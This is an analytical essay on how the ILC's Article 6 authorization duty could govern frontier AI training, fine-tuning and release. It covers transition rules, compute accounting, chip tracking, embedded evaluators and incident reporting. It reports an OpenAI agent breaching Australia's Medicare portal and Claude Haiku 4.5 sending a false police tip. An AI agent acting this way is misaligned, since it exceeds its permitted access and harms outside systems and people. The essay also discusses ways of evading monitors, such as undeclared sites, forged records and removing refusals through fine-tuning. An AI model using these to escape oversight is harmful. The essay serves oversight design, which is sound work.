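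Even a careful publisher will miss some of what fine-tuning can add to a model, because someone may find a better training method a year later or have data the publisher lacked. Refusing open release too often would also deprive outsiders of the chance to study models and adapt them cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that in 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act as capabilities grew. That conclusion concerned much weaker models than those of 2026.

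Williams and colleagues expect that rules on original developers will be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The same division suits Article 6. The main duty should fall on the publisher, but modifiers should also have to apply for authorization if their purpose is on a short list. The clearest case under paragraph 1(c) is someone who sets out to turn a harmless model into a weapon, and without that list they would not need the State's permission.

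### Would every user of open weights need a licence?

Since paragraph 1(c) isn't limited to "major" changes, critics could fairly say that it might cover almost any fine-tuning, so every start-up, university and hobbyist that fine-tunes a model would have to apply for authorization. A regulator could not read that many applications.

Article 6 covers a change only if it may create a risk of significant transboundary harm, and a very low probability of merely significant harm is not enough. The International Law Commission says it defined risk this way partly to avoid imposing duties on "virtually any activity". A shop that fine-tunes a small model to answer customers' emails is outside Article 6, and so is nearly everyone who downloads open weights.

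A capable model that very many people modify is a harder problem. If 100,000 people fine-tune it, and each has a one in ten million chance of contributing to a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is about 1%. No single project seems risky enough to need a licence, but the total risk is too high to ignore. This is another reason to assess the risk at publication, because one developer's decision to publish the model makes all 100,000 projects possible.

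The State could issue a general permit for modifiers. This suits ordinary fine-tuning, where each project carries little risk and the projects are similar. Anyone could start without applying, as long as the project avoided the listed purposes and the modifier did not distribute a version with its safeguards removed. For more capable models, the permit could also require a standard safety test supplied by the publisher.

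ControlAI's automatic approval for applications that do not significantly increase capability would also reduce the number that need review. However, fine-tuning that only removes refusals adds no capability, so it would be approved automatically even if the model could then explain how to make a pathogen. Approval should be automatic only if the model's dangerous capabilities have not improved and its safeguards have not weakened.

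If the developer keeps the weights, the regulator can control fine-tuning almost entirely through conditions in the developer's licence. It could require the developer to screen customers' training data, run the same safety tests on each customized version, and refuse fine-tuning for the listed purposes unless the customer has permission. The drug company would then deal only with the developer, much as it does now.

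None of this stops a malicious person who has open weights and is willing to train without a permit. But a permit requirement makes the project illegal as soon as training starts, so the police can act before an attack. A State can meet Article 6 without catching everyone, because due diligence is a duty of effort. However, a State that had no say over the original publication, such as Iceland in the student's case, can regulate only the people who modify the weights. Its protection depends heavily on how carefully the publisher's State made its decision.

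## What happens to existing models and training already under way?

Once a State requires authorization, Article 6(2) extends the requirement to covered activities already in progress, so a developer can't avoid it by starting before the rule exists. Operators may need time to comply, and the State decides whether work stops or continues in the meantime. If the State then refuses authorization, the International Law Commission assumes that the State will stop the activity.

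Paragraph 2 of Article 6 allows a delay but not a permanent exemption. After the US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict standards for new power plants and exempted most old ones, utilities kept many old plants running for decades. An exemption for existing AI models would encourage developers to keep building on them.

The State must also review authorizations it has already issued. At first there would be almost no AI authorizations to review. The duty would matter later, if a State had granted its first licences using crude tests and then found better tests.

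### How the rule on existing activities changed

The International Law Commission (1993) debated a draft in which its rapporteur, Julio Barboza, proposed that a State should warn operators who lacked authorization. They could continue the activity while they obtained authorization, but the State would be liable for any harm. One view was that a warning was too weak and the State should order operators to comply. Others pointed out that an activity might have run for years without hurting anyone, and that new demands could look like a change to the operator's investment contract.

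By 1994 the International Law Commission had replaced the warning with a duty to "direct" operators to obtain authorization. It had also softened the liability clause, so that a State could let the activity continue "at its own risk".

In 1996, the International Law Commission reasoned that a duty to comply immediately could put a State in breach the moment it accepted the articles, perhaps over activities it did not yet know about. The State still had to make reasonable efforts to find those activities, and could not wait for other governments or companies to report them. The Commission meant the words "at its own risk" to give the State a reason to hurry. Members disagreed about whether those words made the State liable for harm that occurred before authorization, or only left the matter open for negotiation.

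When the International Law Commission moved the rule into the article on authorization in 1998, it dropped the phrase, probably because the phrase referred to a chapter on compensation and the Commission had decided the year before to deal with prevention first. The Commission also removed a passage from the commentary about States that refused permission but failed to stop the activity. Under the 1996 version, such a State would have been presumed to know of and consent to the activity.

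The final text still lets a State either stop a dangerous activity or allow it to continue, but no longer states an adverse consequence for allowing it. Article 3 partly fills this gap, because a State that lets a hazardous training run continue without safeguards could breach its duty of due diligence, even though paragraph 2 of Article 6 lets work continue.

In 2000 the International Law Commission added the duty to review old permits. Pemmaraju warned that paragraph 2 could conflict with acquired rights and foreign investment and lead to international claims. He left States to resolve such conflicts under their own law and their other obligations. Germany faced an investment arbitration over its exit from nuclear power, and in 2021 it agreed to pay the Swedish company Vattenfall about €1.4 billion to end the case. A State that hosts foreign developers can reduce its exposure to such claims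 by treating them like domestic ones, allowing time to comply where the risk of harm permits, and writing into every licence that later safety standards may change it.

### Which existing AI work can a State still license?

A training run in progress is the easiest case, because the developer can stop and resume it, as OpenAI did when it paused its most capable training for eleven days in autumn 2026. The State cannot give prior permission for computation already done, but it can decide whether to authorize the rest of the run and everything the developer plans to do with the model.

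If a transition rule let existing training runs finish without a licence, a continually trained model might never need one, because its training has no set end. The State can instead require the developer to pause training and apply for permission to resume, while letting people keep using the last tested version.

Once a model is finished, only its use continues, so whether paragraph 2 applies depends on how the State has defined the licensed activity. If the licence covers only training, every model finished before the rule took effect falls outside it, however dangerous. The project licence recommended earlier also covers testing and internal use, so a developer would need permission to keep running the model. The later permission for public release would extend this requirement to use by customers.

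Operating a model can also become a covered activity even if nobody changes the model. The International Law Commission says the articles apply to activities "as carried out from time to time", and gives the example of a safe reservoir, which can come within them after an earthquake. Similarly, a model might do poorly on hacking tests in 2026, and researchers might then find a way of prompting it in 2027 that makes it far better at hacking. Nobody has planned a change, so paragraphs 1(b) and 1(c) do not apply, but paragraph 2 arguably does because the activity already exists and now carries a risk that an informed observer would recognize.

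Stored weights are harder to classify. The Commission's example of a weapons stockpile counts as hazardous because it might explode, which a file on a disk can't do. The main danger is theft, and the harm then depends on what the thief does with the file. But if training is covered because of what the model might later do, it would be odd to treat storing the same model as harmless. A State can reasonably require permission to store very dangerous weights, with conditions on their security and on who may load them onto chips.

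Once a developer has published open weights, it cannot recall the copies, so licensing the original publication would serve no purpose. The State can still order the developer to take down its own download page, and it can require licenses of companies that run dangerous copies on its territory.

Once a model has been published, the State of origin can only limit its effects. Article 16 of the Prevention Articles requires that State to develop contingency plans for emergencies, where appropriate with other States, and Article 17 requires it to notify other States without delay of an emergency likely to affect them. If a published model turned out to be good at finding security flaws, the State could test it on widely used software, pass the results to other governments and help companies fix the flaws. That would reduce the harm, but anyone who had downloaded the model would have a head start.

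### How Europe treats old models and old reactors

Article 111(3) of the EU's AI Act gives developers that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not change that deadline. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers need not retrain an old model to correct past actions if doing so is impossible.

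The EU gives every model marketed before 2 August 2025 two years to comply, whatever its risk. That is a long time for AI, and some of these models will have left the market before the deadline. A model still in training on that date got no extra time and had to comply on release. A cutoff based on the marketing date works for duties such as documentation, but Article 6 requires permission for the training itself, so it needs a separate rule for runs in progress.

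European law on old nuclear plants deals more directly with permission. In June 2015 Belgium passed a law allowing two reactors at Doel, near the Dutch border, to run for ten more years. One of them had stopped generating electricity that February, when its original term ended. The operator planned upgrades costing about €700 million. In July 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-411/17, that the extension and the upgrades together were a new project, with environmental risks comparable to those when the reactors first started. The court ruled that Belgium should have assessed those risks before its parliament adopted the law.

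The upgrades mattered to that result, because the same court had held in earlier cases that renewing a permit without any physical work is not a project that needs an assessment. Paragraph 2 of Article 6 goes further, since it applies to an existing activity even if nothing about it changes. *Doel* is more useful as a guide to old models that are modified and returned to use. If a developer trains a retired model further and connects it to new tools, the State should assess the result as carefully as it would a new model.

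The court also ruled that a national court could temporarily keep an unlawful extension in force if closing the reactors would cause a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply that nothing else could avert. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the law in March 2020 but preserved its effects until the end of 2022, so the reactors kept running while the government did the missing assessment.

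In December 2020, the parties to the Espoo Convention on environmental assessment endorsed guidance on extending the life of nuclear plants. They had already found Ukraine in breach for extending the life of two reactors at Rivne by 20 years without an assessment. The guidance is not binding. It calls for deciding case by case whether an extension is a major change, based on factors such as the physical works and any new operating conditions.

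Reactors often have a fixed operating term, which forces someone to decide whether they should continue, but AI models have no such term. During the 1993 debate, the International Law Commission heard that the draft did not provide for periodic renewal of authorizations, and the final Article 6 doesn't either. A State could require renewal by making permission to use a frontier model expire after, say, a year.

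### Should training stop during the review?

Suppose a State's licensing rule takes effect on 1 March 2027. The developer in the worked example began its 87-day run on 11 January, so by then it has used about 1.7 × 10²⁶ of its planned 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run ends on 8 April. If the State gives operators six months to obtain permission, that is almost five months before the deadline, and the regulator could then decide only what happens to the finished model.

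Stopping the run on 1 March removes the risk from further training. But if the State then waited six months for other governments to reply, idle chips would cost about $883 million, more than twice the run's compute budget. Even if the developer found other work for the chips, rivals abroad would keep training, and they might be less careful.

A State has a stronger case for stopping a training run than for stopping the use of an existing model. Nobody depends on a half-trained model, but hospitals and companies may rely on a finished one, as Belgium relied on its reactors. Further training may also add dangerous skills that no test has measured. The State should therefore normally interrupt training and let existing use continue, unless tests show that the model in use has reached a danger limit.

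In 1938, the *Trail Smelter* tribunal let the smelter keep operating under temporary controls and measurements, and it used the results to design the permanent regime of 1941. A regulator could likewise let a training run continue under interim conditions until it makes a final decision. For example, it could bar live internet access and require regular tests on saved copies of the model, then use the test results in that decision.

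### Preventing a rush to start

If every training run that starts before the rule takes effect may continue, developers will start runs early. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour on 100,000 chips costs only $200,000, and it would let a developer claim that a run was "already under way".

The State can prevent this by announcing the rule with a cut-off date that has already passed. Suppose it announces on 1 February that a run will count as existing only if it had used 10% of its planned compute by 25 January. The run in the example reached 10% on about 20 January, so it qualifies. A run that begins on 2 February has to stop on 1 March until the developer has permission. Compute logs and cloud bills would help the regulator check developers' claims. A developer that understated its planned total to reach 10% sooner would need fresh permission to exceed that total.

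Developers will object that a date in the past is retroactive. Fining anyone for having started lawfully would be unfair, but this date only determines how soon they need permission to continue. A long public debate would make the date less effective, because developers could anticipate it. The government should therefore include the date in the bill as first introduced.

The deadlines should also depend on risk, with applications for the most dangerous models and training runs due first. If every application arrived on the same day, the regulator would have to leave some waiting, possibly including the most dangerous. The periods below are suggestions.

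| What exists when the rule takes effect | What the State can still license | What happens during the review | Time to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run that qualifies under the cut-off | The rest of the run and later use | Training continues to the next change of stage, then waits | 14 days |
| Run that does not qualify | The rest of the run and later use | Training stops | No grace period |
| Model that keeps learning | Further learning and use | People use the last tested version; learning stops | 30 days |
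| Finished model in use | Continued use | Use continues with the same tools and on a similar scale | 90 days, or 30 if it is close to a danger limit |
| Stored weights | Storage, if the model is dangerous enough | The developer keeps them locked and does not run them | 90 days |
| Published open weights | Hosting and dangerous uses, but not the original publication | The State tests the model and warns other governments if necessary | 30 days for hosts |

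In the example, pre-training ends on about 10 March, and the next stage, reinforcement learning, would then begin. The regulator could take 30 days to decide whether reinforcement learning may go ahead in containment. Idle chips would cost up to $144 million, about a third of the compute budget, but the pause would be shorter than the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic chose for its next model.

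Other States might still be preparing their replies at that point. Paragraph 2 lets the State of origin allow work to continue pending authorization, so that State could permit the contained training and wait for the replies before authorizing staff use or release. The other States would then be commenting on a model that was already partly or wholly trained, which gives them less say than Article 8 does for a new project, but they could still influence whether the model left containment.

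Open weights need an earlier deadline than anything in the table. A developer that expected a refusal could publish its model the week before the rule took effect, and no later decision could undo the release. A ban on publishing the most capable models during the transition would therefore have to apply from the day it was announced. In the United States, the ban would also be the part of the scheme most open to challenge as a prior restraint, so the government would need strong evidence about the particular models the ban covered.

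## How could licence conditions be monitored?

A regulator could check most conditions of a training licence today with computer logs, cloud bills and site visits, as long as the developer has to let inspectors in. Article 5 already obliges the State to set up suitable monitoring. A run in another country that doesn't cooperate is much harder to check, and nobody can yet confirm how a trained model will behave by examining its inner workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, therefore concentrates on what developers do with their computers. According to the brief, the amount, use and rough location of computing power can be verified now or in the near future.

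### What an inspector would need to see

| Licence condition | What the inspector would need to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | The number and type of chips, their hours of use and how busy they were, at every site | Sites the developer did not declare |
| Hold points | A log showing when training stopped, and proof of which weights the testers received | Another copy of the model may have kept training |
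| Containment and internet access | A map of the networks, the firewall settings and records of outgoing connections | Someone can change the settings the day after a visit |
| Weight security | Who can open or copy the weights, how much data leaves the site, and the results of simulated break-ins | A careful thief leaves little trace |
| No unlicensed runs | Every large group of chips the developer owns or rents, and what each one did | The developer has to prove that something did not happen |
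| Incident reports | The developer's internal list of incidents and its agents' raw logs | The developer may not have noticed the incident |

An inspector can test some of these conditions directly. To check containment, for example, the inspector can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. The inspector can also check part of weight security by calculating how long a theft would take. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in just over two hours. If the site limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives the security staff a fair chance of noticing.

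To monitor the ban on unlicensed runs, the inspector has to start with the chips and account for how they were used over time, because a secret run would not be in the developer's training records.

### Developers' records

Developers keep extensive training records for their own purposes, including the model's error at each step, the data it has seen, saved copies of the model and chip failures. These records are the best evidence available of compliance with compute limits and hold points. However, the licensee produces them itself, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

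A tamper-evident log lets a regulator detect later changes to a developer's records. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The developer sends the newest fingerprint to the regulator every day, which reveals nothing about the contents. If someone edits last month's entry, every later fingerprint changes and no longer matches the regulator's list. Software developers already use this method to track changes to code. The regulator can't tell from the log whether an entry was true when the developer wrote it.

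Fingerprints also help at hold points. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate verification problem, since a good test result is useless if the developer tested one model and ran another. The testers can fingerprint the weights they examined, and an inspector can later check that fingerprint against the file from which training resumed.

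An inspector can check whether a training record describes real training by repeating part of that training. The inspector picks a saved copy of the model at random, runs the next few hundred steps on trusted chips with the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the developer's next saved copy. Repeating a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $140,000 at the prices used earlier. The match is never perfect, because chips that add numbers in a different order round them differently, so the inspector has to allow a small margin.

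Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested related checks on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) and caught every kind of forged training record known from earlier research. These results are encouraging, but frontier training runs are vastly larger than the ones tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers partial re-running among many other methods, cautions that developers and governments have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

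### Reports from cloud providers

Under Article 6, cloud companies could check that a developer has a licence before providing access to a large number of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar system, in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model and the cloud provider confirms the notification before providing the chips. The Board considers this system technically feasible and compares it to airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking customers' identities.

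Such monitoring is still mostly a proposal. The United States came closest with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report plans for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. The Commerce Department then proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the cloud proposal had become a final rule.

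A provider knows who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long, and where the chips are. It usually doesn't know what the customer is training, and it sees only its own part of the work. If a developer spread a 10²⁶ FLOP run evenly over five providers, each would see a job of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator therefore needs reports on jobs well below the licence threshold, and someone has to add up each customer's jobs across providers.

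The largest developers own or control some of their data centres. Reports from those data centres come from the licensee itself or a close business partner, so they are worth little more as evidence than the developer's own records. Developers can also rent computing capacity abroad, which the Board mentions as a way around controls that depend on location. A licence can require the developer to declare foreign capacity, but the regulator may need the host State's help to check the declaration.

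### Does the computation add up?

The most useful single check compares the work a developer says it did with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a licence allows 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer declares that it trained a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for pre-training, that comes to:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The inspector now does the calculation from the hardware side. The site has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Counters on the chips suggest that they achieved 40% of that peak on average, a figure engineers call utilization. The run lasted 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds:

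50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The chips apparently did 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP more work than the developer declared, and slightly exceeded the limit. There may be an innocent explanation, such as work repeated after a crash or tests run on the chips. Many developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Doing this throughout a run raises the work from 6 operations per weight per token to about 8, which would be more than enough to explain the gap. The licence has to specify whether such repeated work counts towards the limit.

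The inspector should still ask for the logs, because the unexplained remainder is larger than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the lower threshold discussed earlier, it could include an entire run that needed its own licence.

| What the inspector assumes or discovers | Total FLOP | Compared with the declared 9 × 10²⁵ | Over the 10²⁶ limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 40% utilization | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 15% more | Yes, barely |
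| Utilization was really 35% | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | About the same | No |
| Utilization was really 45% | 1.17 × 10²⁶ | 30% more | Yes |
| 10,000 more chips at a second site, for the same 60 days at 40% | 1.24 × 10²⁶ | 38% more | Yes |
| The chips used a shorter number format that doubles their peak speed, still at 40% | 2.07 × 10²⁶ | 130% more | Yes |

An error of five percentage points in the utilization estimate would be enough to explain the whole discrepancy. The limit corresponds to 38.6% utilization, so a regulator could not fairly revoke a licence based on an estimate of "about 40%". It would need counter readings from the whole run, or step-by-step training logs that it had checked by repeating part of the run.

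The second site is a worse problem because better measurements at the first site will never reveal it, though cloud reports, purchase records and electricity contracts might. The inspector also has to know which number format the developer used, a detail that is easy to overlook, because many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

Even at 100% utilization, which no real training run achieves, these chips could have done only 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days at the original number format. If the licence had allowed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the inspector could have ruled out a breach at that site from the number of chips, the number format and the number of days, without estimating utilization. A regulator that wants simple inspections could therefore limit the number of chips and days as well as the total computation.

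### Inspecting data centres and measuring chips

A visit to a data centre can confirm how many chips it holds, what type they are and how cables connect them. Comparing a random sample of serial numbers with the purchase records will reveal a large mismatch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead of the buildings, which makes sense because a company can move chips between visits. It also argues that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. This helps a national regulator, which can be given access by statute.

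Meters could monitor power use between visits. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the 50,000 chips in the example draw 70 megawatts. Another 10,000 at the same site would add 14 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from the electricity company. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters, and monitors for the traffic between chips, that engineers could add to existing hardware. These devices don't show what the chips are calculating, so a meter can't distinguish a licensed run from an unlicensed one.

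Traffic between chips is more revealing. In pre-training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the same weights, while a model answering customers' questions needs fast links only within small groups of chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model attempting tasks produces similar traffic. Traffic patterns alone would therefore be a weak basis for an accusation.

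The idea of checking training through the chips goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, while the developer keeps a record of each training run. An inspector later collects a random sample of chips and asks the developer to show which declared run produced each fingerprint. The scheme also tracks chips from the factory, so that nobody can assemble a large unregistered stock.

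Inspectors could probably detect a secret training run by checking a small random sample of a developer's chips. If the run used 10% of the chips, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If it used 1%, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used. These figures assume that the chips' software keeps accurate records and that the inspectors' list includes every chip.

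Some of the technology for monitoring licence conditions already exists. The newest AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets a developer and an evaluator run a test they have both reviewed and get the score, without revealing the model's weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. The Board doubts that confidential computing would resist every method available to a State. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away.

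Chips that can produce proof of what kind of work they have done are further off. The Board expects sophisticated versions to take a few years to develop and install widely, and suggests starting with self-reporting and tamper-evident records. A licensing State should not wait for these chips, because its inspectors can ask for information that no chip will provide.

### Evaluators inside the company

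The closest thing to a resident inspector at an AI developer is a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic announced on 15 October that the team had begun to receive access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

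METR's first big report from inside Anthropic came out three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including data on training compute, to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. An outside inspector could hardly have answered that question. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

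Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a much wider power than the one it announced in October, though the work had started before that announcement. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

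A British House of Commons committee then tried to see the full version. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused because the missing material could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

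A licensing authority should never have to send such a letter. The licence can give the regulator a right to see everything the resident evaluators see, and set separate rules for what the public may read. Anthropic's commercial argument for secrecy gives some reason to limit publication, but very little reason to withhold information from a regulator whose staff would commit a crime by leaking it.

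OpenAI chose a different arrangement for the four outside groups, including METR, that it announced in November 2026. Each group works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The groups still have more freedom than METR had that June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each withdraw midway from an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

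These evaluators depend on AI companies for more than money. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it free use of their models through access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, as IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports, and is funded by gifts from individuals, charitable grants and some government money. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

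*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about staffing also seems right, since METR's report took about 27 person-weeks to study one question at one company, and a licence would raise dozens of questions.

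The evaluators' lack of authority matters most for Article 6 and is also the easiest problem to fix. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. If the licence makes access a condition of training, the developer cannot withdraw access without losing permission to train. The evaluators could still come from a non-profit, as long as the State appoints them and receives their findings first.

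METR can already disagree publicly with a developer it reviews. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the company's August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could only publish that conclusion, whereas a regulator could bring forward the next hold point if a licensed developer's evaluators reached it.

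Better access doesn't make the tests more reliable. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A regulator could write such standards into its licences, and would probably have to revise them every year.

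Evaluators who know a developer's secrets also become targets for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but called the incidents near-misses. A State that sends inspectors into every frontier developer would make those inspectors targets too, and should hold them to the same security standard as the developers.

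### Incidents, late reports and whistleblowers

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

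Anthropic had its own case in July, when its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did no harm. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The word "detecting" matters because the reporting deadlines in existing laws mostly run from when the developer learns of an incident. California's SB 53 allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. A developer that takes two months to read its logs could still meet these deadlines. SB 53 also focuses on incidents that cause injury or point to a catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have required a report on the police tip.

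A licence for frontier training should set deadlines for both finding and reporting incidents. For example, the developer could have to search its agents' logs every day for contact with systems outside the test environment, and report any unauthorized contact within 24 hours of finding it. Most reports would concern minor incidents, but the same failure of containment can let an agent send a false tip or carry out a serious intrusion. Learning about the failure from a false tip would let the regulator respond after less harm has been done.

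The inspector can then compare the reports with the raw logs for a few randomly chosen days. If the logs contain incidents that the developer never reported, the regulator knows that monitoring has failed, whether the developer hid the incidents or missed them.

The Medicare breach also involved two States, so once the United States had received a report, it might have had to inform Australia under Articles 12 and 17. The breach was probably too minor to count as an emergency and might not count as physical harm, but a regulator doesn't have to settle those questions before informing the other government. The simplest rule would require the developer to notify its regulator and the owner of the affected system at the same time, and the regulator to inform the other government within a day.

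Some breaches leave no evidence in the logs. If a manager decides to skip a test, or asks an engineer to describe one run as two, the only evidence may be what an employee remembers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four main ways to verify what developers do, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes in its "personnel-based" layers. These programmes have the advantage of working even if the hardware monitoring fails.

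Employees have had reasons to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. SB 53 now bars large developers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic dangers, but its main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. They may well not cover an engineer who launches an unlicensed run or a contractor who installs the chips. A licensing statute should protect anyone who works on a covered run, including embedded evaluators, and let them report to the regulator without telling the company first.

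An accusation is not proof, of course, and a disgruntled employee may be wrong. It does tell the inspector which logs to read.

### When States check each other

A regulator inspecting its own licensee can demand documents, enter buildings and prosecute people who lie. If it suspects that a chip's software has given a false reading, it can send an inspector to check. Other States have none of these powers under the Prevention Articles, which give States likely to suffer harm a right to information but no right to inspect. If a dispute lasts six months, Article 19 lets either side demand an impartial fact-finding commission, but the commission has no express power to enter a data centre.

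The technical problem also changes when rival states monitor each other. A developer that tampers with a power meter risks prosecution by its own government, but a rival government might do the tampering itself, with help from an intelligence service. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore expects that chips and monitors would need stronger protection, and that several countries would have to check the designs for back doors. Each side would also worry that the monitors were spying on it, since even a chip count or a location can reveal something of military value.

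Experts disagree about whether hardware can solve this. The estimates the Board collected range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to get ready for production at scale, to "total impossibility". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* addresses this uncertainty by proposing six largely independent layers: one built into the chips, two that use separate devices attached to them, and three that rely on people. A State that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. The design is sensible, but it is a research plan, and no two States have tried it on a real training run.

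The Board also suggests neutral data centres, which rival States would build and guard jointly. Developers would run the most sensitive computations there, under monitors that both sides had inspected. This arrangement would be slow and expensive, and a developer would have to entrust its most valuable files to a shared facility.

Arms control offers a less demanding model. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They watched the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not inspect the production lines. Inspectors at the edge of a data centre could similarly measure the electricity it used and the data it sent out. These measurements could reveal an undeclared expansion or a sudden jump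 in activity, but much less about what the model was learning. For that, the other State would still depend on the host's regulator.

States could begin with the data their own regulators already collect. Each could share the chip count, dates and total computation for every licensed run, together with a statement from its resident evaluators that the figures agree. Other States could compare these figures with satellite images, chip sales and power use. A State that reported 50,000 chips at a site drawing enough electricity for 200,000 would need to explain the difference.

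## What must a State do when conditions are broken?

When a developer breaks the conditions of its training licence, the State must respond but can choose how. Article 6(3) requires "such actions as appropriate", including ending the authorization where necessary. The International Law Commission says this gives the State the flexibility it needs to make the operator comply. For example, a regulator could send a warning letter over a late report and order an immediate shutdown after a failure of containment.

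The State's most severe responses are to terminate the authorization and, where appropriate, also to prohibit the activity altogether. The Commission treats these as separate steps, so a developer that has only lost its authorization could apply again with a better plan.

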